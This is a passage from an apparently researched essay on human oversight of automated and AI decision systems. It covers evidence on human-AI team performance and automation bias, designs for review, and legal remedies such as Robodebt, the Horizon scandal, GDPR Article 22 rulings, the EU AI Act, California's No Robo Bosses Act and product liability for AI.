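Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both patterns. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. For every 100 reviews, people must have overturned at least four of the AI's correct answers. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the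 AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a second meta-analysis by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis, but the results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

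AI agents searched for these papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the results agree with the earlier analysis by people, which is reassuring.

These results undermine the common assumption that a person and a machine together must be better than either alone. They don't mean that organisations should remove people whenever an AI scores higher. The experiments compared the combination with whichever of the two performed better alone, and an organisation may not know which that is until it has tested both on its own cases. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters, which a person might prevent even if she lowers the average score.

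### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they give people tasks that research suggests they can't do, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that such policies also legitimise flawed tools. An agency can point to the official who signs off each decision instead of explaining why it uses a questionable algorithm, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green's objection applies before any accident, because the promise of oversight helps get the tool approved.

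An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), supports the first part of his argument. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation.

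It's hard to blame human supervisors for missing discrimination by an automated system. A rejected applicant may have a slightly weaker record than the one the system preferred, so each rejection can look reasonable. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, and supervisors who handle one file at a time have no opportunity to do that.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. They reply that organisations can design oversight properly, and they set out the conditions for doing so. Overseers need access to relevant information and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available.

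That is a useful checklist, and Green's strongest evidence concerns arrangements that fail it. But meeting the checklist doesn't show that an arrangement works. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on their framework to four uses of AI, including hiring and air traffic control. They found unclear roles, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave the work to the other, but they didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors. Green would require the agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval before using the algorithm. That seems right for decisions as serious as taking away someone's income.

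### Judging first

If a recommendation biases reviewers, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. DWP does something similar by hiding its model's risk ratings from the employees who review requests for advances. When reviewers decide first, an organisation can compare their decisions with the recommendations and look again at any case where the two differ.

Whether this reduces errors depends mostly on how accurately the disagreements are resolved. Suppose that a reviewer who can't see the tool's answers is right 90 percent of the time, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. She will disagree with the tool on 180 of its 200 errors and on 980 of its 9,800 correct outputs. If a colleague then resolves these 1,160 disagreements and is also right 90 percent of the time, he makes 116 mistakes. With the 20 errors that nobody questioned, the total is 136, down from 200.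 But if he is right only 80 percent of the time, the total rises to 252.

The calculation is optimistic, because people and software often find the same cases difficult. The method is also expensive, because a person still has to judge every case. It suits decisions that an organisation would otherwise pay two people to make, such as reading mammograms in Swedish clinics, which use two radiologists.

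### Sending people the uncertain cases

A cheaper option is to let the tool handle the cases where its confidence is high and send people the rest. Suppose the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence contain 100 of the tool's 200 errors. The reviewer who previously added more errors than she caught now catches 30 and adds only nine, so the total falls to 179. Her skill is unchanged, but one in ten of the outputs she sees is now wrong, and she can spend ten times as long on each. She may also pay more attention when errors are this common.

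New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after injuries, announced a system of this kind in 2018. Software would accept straightforward claims, and staff would handle complex or incomplete ones. The software could not decline a claim, so its mistakes would cost the corporation money but would not deprive an injured person of treatment.

Routing uncertain cases to a reviewer works only if the tool is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. If a language model is overconfident, many of its errors will not reach the reviewer. Even in the example above, nobody looks at the other 100 errors unless the organisation also checks a random sample of the confident cases.

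*AutoAnalysis* offers some support for dividing up the work, since combinations of people and AI did better when each had separate parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The results at Zhou's hospital are a more basic reason to test any arrangement locally. Its doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with detection software and 41.8 percent without it, so their unit stopped using the software.

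### Warnings and test errors

A second system can flag which recommendations a reviewer should check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

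This is encouraging, especially since training alone had not solved the problem. But the trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Half the recommendations were wrong, which gave the doctors an unusually good reason to watch the lights. In a clinic where 2 percent are wrong, doctors would mostly see green and might stop checking those cases. Bainbridge thought that people watching for rare events might need "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing lights would confuse them.

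Supervisors can also insert known errors to keep reviewers alert. Airport security does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of luggage. But Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers who trust a system less might catch more errors but also reverse more correct outputs.

Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were tests should reduce that danger. The tests also let the organisation estimate how often a reviewer catches errors, which it needs to know. If she catches 30 of 100 inserted errors, her catch rate is probably between 21 and 39 percent. The organisation can estimate how often she wrongly reverses outputs by having a specialist re-examine a sample of those she overturned. It can then work out whether her review helps. However, the inserted errors must resemble real ones, and someone must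 remove them before they affect a claimant.

### Time and authority

A reviewer who can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a report to reject it has very little real authority. The organisation could make the two choices equally easy by asking for a short reason either way. It could also protect staff who override the tool for good reasons and turn out to be wrong. It shouldn't aim simply for more overrides, because the reviewer in the first calculation overrode the tool 158 times and increased the number of errors.

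Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people showed less of this bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Later reviews of the research cautioned that this evidence was not conclusive, but it suggests that managers should judge human reviewers on accuracy rather than speed. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort.

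Reviewers also need practice at deciding for themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators so rarely experience failure. The Polish doctors had days without the software and still found fewer adenomas, so an organisation should measure the results rather than assume that some unaided work is enough.

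### Supervising the whole system

Many errors that reviewers miss case by case are easier to see across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from oversight of a system's performance over weeks or months. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, while a safety officer looks for patterns across all the reports and a senior doctor can suspend the tool. A compliance officer would check that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties.

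A random sample is enough to detect large changes. Suppose specialists carefully re-examine 200 of a tool's decisions each week. At an error rate of 2 percent, they should find about four errors. If the rate rises to 10 percent, they should find about 20, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. They can also compare groups, as Amsterdam did in its welfare pilot, so that finding a bias doesn't depend on a caseworker noticing something odd about one applicant.

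Checking a sample of cases protects future applicants better than current ones. Most of the people whose cases the tool got wrong this week won't be in the sample, and it may not reveal discrimination against a group of only a few dozen applicants. These people still need a way to challenge the decision themselves.

Some systems also act too fast for anyone to intervene. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the process. A policy that only requires a person to watch the process lets the builder avoid deciding whether it should be built.

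## Rights to a human decision, an explanation and a challenge

In 2015 the Australian government began using software to look for people it might have overpaid in benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported with their tax records, going back to the financial year 2010–11. According to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual earnings evenly over every fortnight.

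### A false debt, step by step

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits. Her benefits depend on what she earns each fortnight, and she truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Averaging her annual earnings over 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 when she had no job, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

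The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. The real rules were complicated, so suppose she received A$550 a fortnight and the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. Had she earned A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have lost 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 of each payment. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,850, which the government asks her to repay although she was entitled to all of it.

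Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount all year. It can also understate what a dishonest person owes. If the woman had secretly earned the whole A$26,000 while on benefit, averaging would have counted only half of it against her. An expert who reported to the royal commission explained in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that a student's academic year doesn't match the tax year. The method therefore worked best for people in steady jobs, who are the least likely to need benefits.

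The government's only evidence against the woman was an average, but she had to disprove it. She could do so with old payslips, if she still had them.

### Who knew and who answered

According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian regulator APRA, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such rulings, so the scheme continued for everyone else. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that same year.

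The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became policy, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

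The scheme cost more than it saved. InQueensland (2023) reports that the government expected to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million, while the scheme cost A$971 million. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Of that, A$1.76 billion was in debts that people had never owed, which the government cancelled or refunded.

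It is less clear who has been held responsible for the scheme. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission used a sealed chapter to recommend civil or criminal action against several people. In 2024 the public service found that 12 officials had breached its code of conduct. Cassandra Goldie, who leads the Australian Council of Social Service, welcomed the 2025 settlement but said the people who designed and authorised Robodebt still had not been held to account.

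A right to human review might not have helped the woman with the false debt. A reviewer who looked only at the same average would have confirmed the debt. She needed the government to prove she owed the money before collecting any of it.

### When courts assume that the computer works

British subpostmasters, who run local post office branches, faced a similar problem in criminal courts. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for theft and false accounting.

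Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. Courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office had supported the change, calling the old rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

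Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* traces the presumption that computers work correctly to two mistaken beliefs: that operators can usually see computer errors and that operators usually cause them. Subpostmasters couldn't see Horizon's errors, and the Post Office didn't disclose the bugs it knew about to the people it prosecuted. Defendants could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office held the evidence they needed. Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015. Before Horizon, the average was six a year.

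The presumption was not the only cause. According to Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024), courts apparently did not formally invoke it in the Horizon cases, though it still influenced them. The Ministry of Justice also pointed out that a different rule of evidence wouldn't stop a prosecutor from deliberately hiding documents. But if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had to examine the bugs and let a court question its witnesses about them.

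In 2019 a group of subpostmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon was unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions. But courts still presumed that computers work correctly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether prosecutors should again have to show that software works, as Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports. The ministry worried that this requirement could slow down cases with large volumes of digital evidence, so it also asked whether the law should treat text messages differently from data that software generates. The presumption was still in force that autumn.

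### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

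An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for an explanation and asked it to erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it called the details a trade secret and said its clients made the decisions. But lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the company that could explain the score would have had no duty to do so.

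The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. Credit scoring may still be legal under one of the exceptions, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

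A bank employee's signature therefore makes little difference if she nearly always follows the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment the same way. But the court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a bank refuses 60 percent of applicants with low scores, its lawyers could argue that its staff exercise judgement. An applicant can't easily rebut this without the bank's records, which a regulator can request.

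### What an organisation must explain

A second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying the company had explained enough, although the company had provided nothing new since losing. CK sued again. The information she had been given suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made it even harder to understand why she had been turned down.

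An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the data used to score her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to see a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's explanation.

The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" and must be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she probably couldn't follow either.

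Such an explanation is much more useful to most people than a formula. If the company has the wrong address, CK can correct it. But she still wouldn't know whether people who move house are worse at paying their phone bills. She would also have to trust that the explanation is true, which in her case was the original problem.

The ruling helps with that by limiting the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

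These rights may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group, argues that a company could then justify automation merely because it had designed its service that way (*The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, 2026). The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped this amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

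The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament has agreed its own. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would let organisations treat a request for data as excessive if they could show that the person making it had an "abusive intention", such as when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. CK's persistence wouldn't fit that description, though a company might still argue that it did.

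### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of Article 22's three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

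The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A decision should count as solely automated if the official's approval is plainly nominal, for example because they spend ten seconds on each case and accept every recommendation.

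But if the human involvement is meaningful, the Act's four safeguards don't apply, so an organisation has a reason to overstate its reviewers' role. The affected person can't see how long the official spent on her file. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and minimum requirements for reviewers' time and authority would make the test easier to apply.

DWP's reviewers decide on benefit advances without seeing the model's risk rating, so their involvement in a refusal looks meaningful. A refused claimant therefore probably can't use the Act's safeguards, only the ordinary appeal. It is less clear whether selecting her for review is itself a significant decision. British courts deciding such questions may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

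### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the makers and the users of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, that lenders use to judge creditworthiness, and that employers use to hire or dismiss people. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging only divided annual income by 26. The GDPR does not exclude such software.

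Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, given that doctors trained to question AI have still followed its faulty advice.

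Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is being used to make or assist decisions about them. A reviewer who has no time to read the file or no power to reject a recommendation would not meet the oversight requirement. But the person affected would have trouble finding that out, so she depends on a regulator to inspect the arrangement.

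Article 86 gives her the right to ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so she keeps this right even if a person signs off on the decision. However, it doesn't entitle her to a new decision, and she needs some other law for that.

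Most of this does not apply yet. The EU adopted changes to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the later dates to delays in technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Someone who loses a benefit in early 2027 therefore can't rely on Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 may not help much either, because it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

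### Firing by software in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must first corroborate the decision, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

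The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that examines timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A manager checks the employee's file, sees that she is on protected leave, and can't use the output to dismiss her.

The example also shows a weakness in the law, which lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other relevant information. A manager could do more than click a button and still repeat the software's mistake if he checked only the timecards, saw that the employee had been absent, and corroborated the decision without opening her file.

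An employer that relied primarily on the software must tell the employee so in writing, state that a person corroborated the output, and name someone she can contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the software used. But the law doesn't define "primarily", and the employer is the first to judge whether its reliance on the software qualifies. An employee who gets no notice can't tell whether the software played a small part or the employer broke the law.

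Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion, and would usually have required employers to notify people before using such a system. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, as Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He had a point about notices, since people stop reading them if even routine spreadsheets require one. But the narrower law offers nothing to job applicants rejected by software, who are even less likely than employees to know what happened.

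### Protection or burden?

All these laws leave some of the work to the person affected.

| Law | What she must know | What she may have to show | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | That a computer made or largely determined the decision, and who ran it | That it affected her significantly and that any human role was nominal | Ask for an explanation, then complain to a regulator or go to court |
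| UK Act of 2025 | That the decision was automated, which the organisation must tell her | That human involvement was not meaningful, if the organisation claims it was | Comment, ask for human intervention or contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | That the organisation used a high-risk system, which it must tell her | That the decision affected her significantly | Ask for an explanation, then use another law to challenge the decision |
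| California's Act | That her employer relied primarily on software, which it must tell her | If she got no notice, that it did so anyway | Ask about her data, or complain to the labor commissioner |

Supporters of such rights can point out that one determined person may help many others. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained about her own score, and the resulting judgment applies throughout the EU. CK's dispute over a cheap phone contract overturned a general rule on trade secrets. Neither would have had much reason to begin without a right to ask for an explanation. An organisation that expects people to ask for reasons may also keep better records and think harder about what it automates.

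The first complaint in the SCHUFA case came in 2018 and the judgment in 2023. CK won her case in 2019 but was still seeking a proper explanation in 2025. Hardly anyone would spend that long on a contract worth €10 a month, and a person who has just lost her income has less time and money for a dispute than CK did.

The fraud tool in the earlier example wrongly flagged 4,950 honest claimants. Suppose the benefits department stops their payments and one in ten challenges the decision and wins. The other 4,455 still go without money they were entitled to. The 495 who win are probably more likely than the rest to speak the language well, keep their paperwork and know a lawyer. The department may even conclude from the small number of appeals that its tool works.

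Rules that apply before anyone complains avoid much of this. A department that has to prove a debt before collecting it protects everyone on its list, including people who never open the letter. The GDPR's prohibition and California's corroboration rule also work this way in principle. But these rules still need enforcement, and regulators often learn about a problem from a complaint, so dropping the individual rights would be a mistake.

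A successful challenge could also do more to help other people. If Carney's rulings had obliged the Australian department to re-examine every debt based on averaging, Robodebt might have ended two years earlier. None of the four laws in the table expressly requires an organisation that loses one case to check the others.

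## Who pays for the harm

A successful appeal can restore a benefit, but a cancer patient can't get back the months in which doctors might have cured her. She can only seek money, and she first has to find someone who is legally liable.

Suppose a woman has a chest scan. The hospital's software for marking suspicious spots marks nothing, and the radiologist concludes that the scan is clear. Ten months later, another scan shows a tumour that has spread. Specialists who review the first scan can see the tumour there.

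### Four ways to claim

She could sue the radiologist for negligence. She would have to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist, and that his failure left her worse off. He clearly owed her a duty. Whether he breached it depends on how visible the tumour was, and experts who know where to look will find it more easily than he could. The software's agreement might not help him much, since such agreement gave a radiologist little or no clear protection with the mock jurors described earlier.

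Proving that the delay made a difference can be even harder. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had negligently told a man that a lump was harmless. The delay in treating his cancer reduced his chance of surviving ten years disease-free from 42 to 25 percent. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for this, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. French courts and many American state courts do compensate people for a lost chance.

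If the radiologist was negligent while doing his job, the hospital that employs him normally has to pay. The patient must prove this, but she doesn't have to show that the hospital itself did anything wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, gives her a defendant who can afford the damages. It doesn't cover the software's errors, because software isn't an employee. If the radiologist did as well as any competent colleague would have, she would have to argue that the hospital was itself negligent, for instance because it gave him 20 seconds for each scan.

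She could also claim against the software's maker under product liability. She would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. A missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. If the tool finds 90 percent of such tumours, as good tools do, hers may be one of the other 10 percent. She would have a much better case if it found only 60 percent of tumours behind the heart, where hers was.

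Finally, a country can compensate patients without requiring either fault or a defect. A patient would then have to prove only that she was injured and that her care caused the injury. Few schemes go that far. Under Denmark's patient compensation scheme, the test is still whether an experienced specialist would have acted differently, though this is more generous to patients than ordinary negligence.

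If the tumour was plain to see, the hospital will probably pay for the radiologist's mistake. If it was faint but the software should have found it, the software's maker may have to pay. If it was so faint that neither the radiologist nor the software could be faulted for missing it, only a no-fault scheme could compensate the patient.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Lawyers long disputed whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles this for the European Union. Software is a product whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

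A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and the patient's lawyer would no doubt compare the software to one. A warning in the manual can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This rule is stricter than the one an American court applied in 1962, when it let an autopilot maker rely on such a warning.

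The patient would probably struggle to get the evidence for her claim. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for tumours behind the heart. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

She can also benefit from presumptions, which are conclusions that a court must draw unless the maker disproves them. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

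- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely and doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

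She must still meet the "likely" standard, which is lower than the one many courts usually apply, but one missed tumour may not be enough. She will probably need figures on how the software performed with other patients. The preamble may help, because it allows a court to find a high-risk product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Every hospital running the same version of a program arguably has the same product, so one patient's victory could help many others.

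Under Article 13, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to an act or omission by a third party, such as the radiologist. The patient can collect the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover some of it from others under national law.

In most countries, the maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Matthias thought the makers of learning machines would have a similar excuse, but the directive narrows it. A maker remains responsible for defects that arise later through updates or machine learning under its control. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias's lift manufacturer would therefore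 have a weaker excuse, although his example involves a half-hour wait rather than an injury.

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. People can't use it to claim compensation if a faulty model stops their benefits or if software rejects their job application because of their age.

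### Where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction, the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026), made the date a day earlier. Products already on the market stay under the old rules from 1985, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two sets of rules will operate side by side for about ten years. But an old program counts as a new product once an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it.

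Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (summer 2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 other countries had drafts. Germany, one of the 12, published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence.

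Austria had only a ministry draft in early December, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until Ireland makes the directive law, an Irish patient normally can't enforce it against a private company, though she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. A patient in Helsinki could therefore win a case that she would lose in Berlin.

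Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. For the UK more broadly, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027.

### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault, including those suing an organisation that used AI rather than the company that made it. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a relevant fault and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, courts could have presumed that the fault caused that output. The claimant would still have had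 to prove that the output caused the harm.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most for harms that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as discrimination. It matters less for the patient, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person made the decision, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to the person. But causation may not be easy to prove when the software shaped that person's decision.

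### Who is driving in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If it breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

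The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She must still be fit to drive and ready to take over if the car signals her to, and she remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If she ignores the signal, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

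Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, got no such request. The British rules would treat a driver in an authorised car more fairly, but they don't apply to driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise, where the driver remains responsible for the driving.

The 2024 Act mainly sets out who answers to regulators and criminal courts, while a 2018 law covers compensation. The car's insurer pays anyone injured while the car was driving itself, including the user-in-charge, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or the software was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

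Drivers can't rely on the immunity yet. The government aimed to start with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services in spring 2026, and it plans to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### Tesla, Air Canada and Workday

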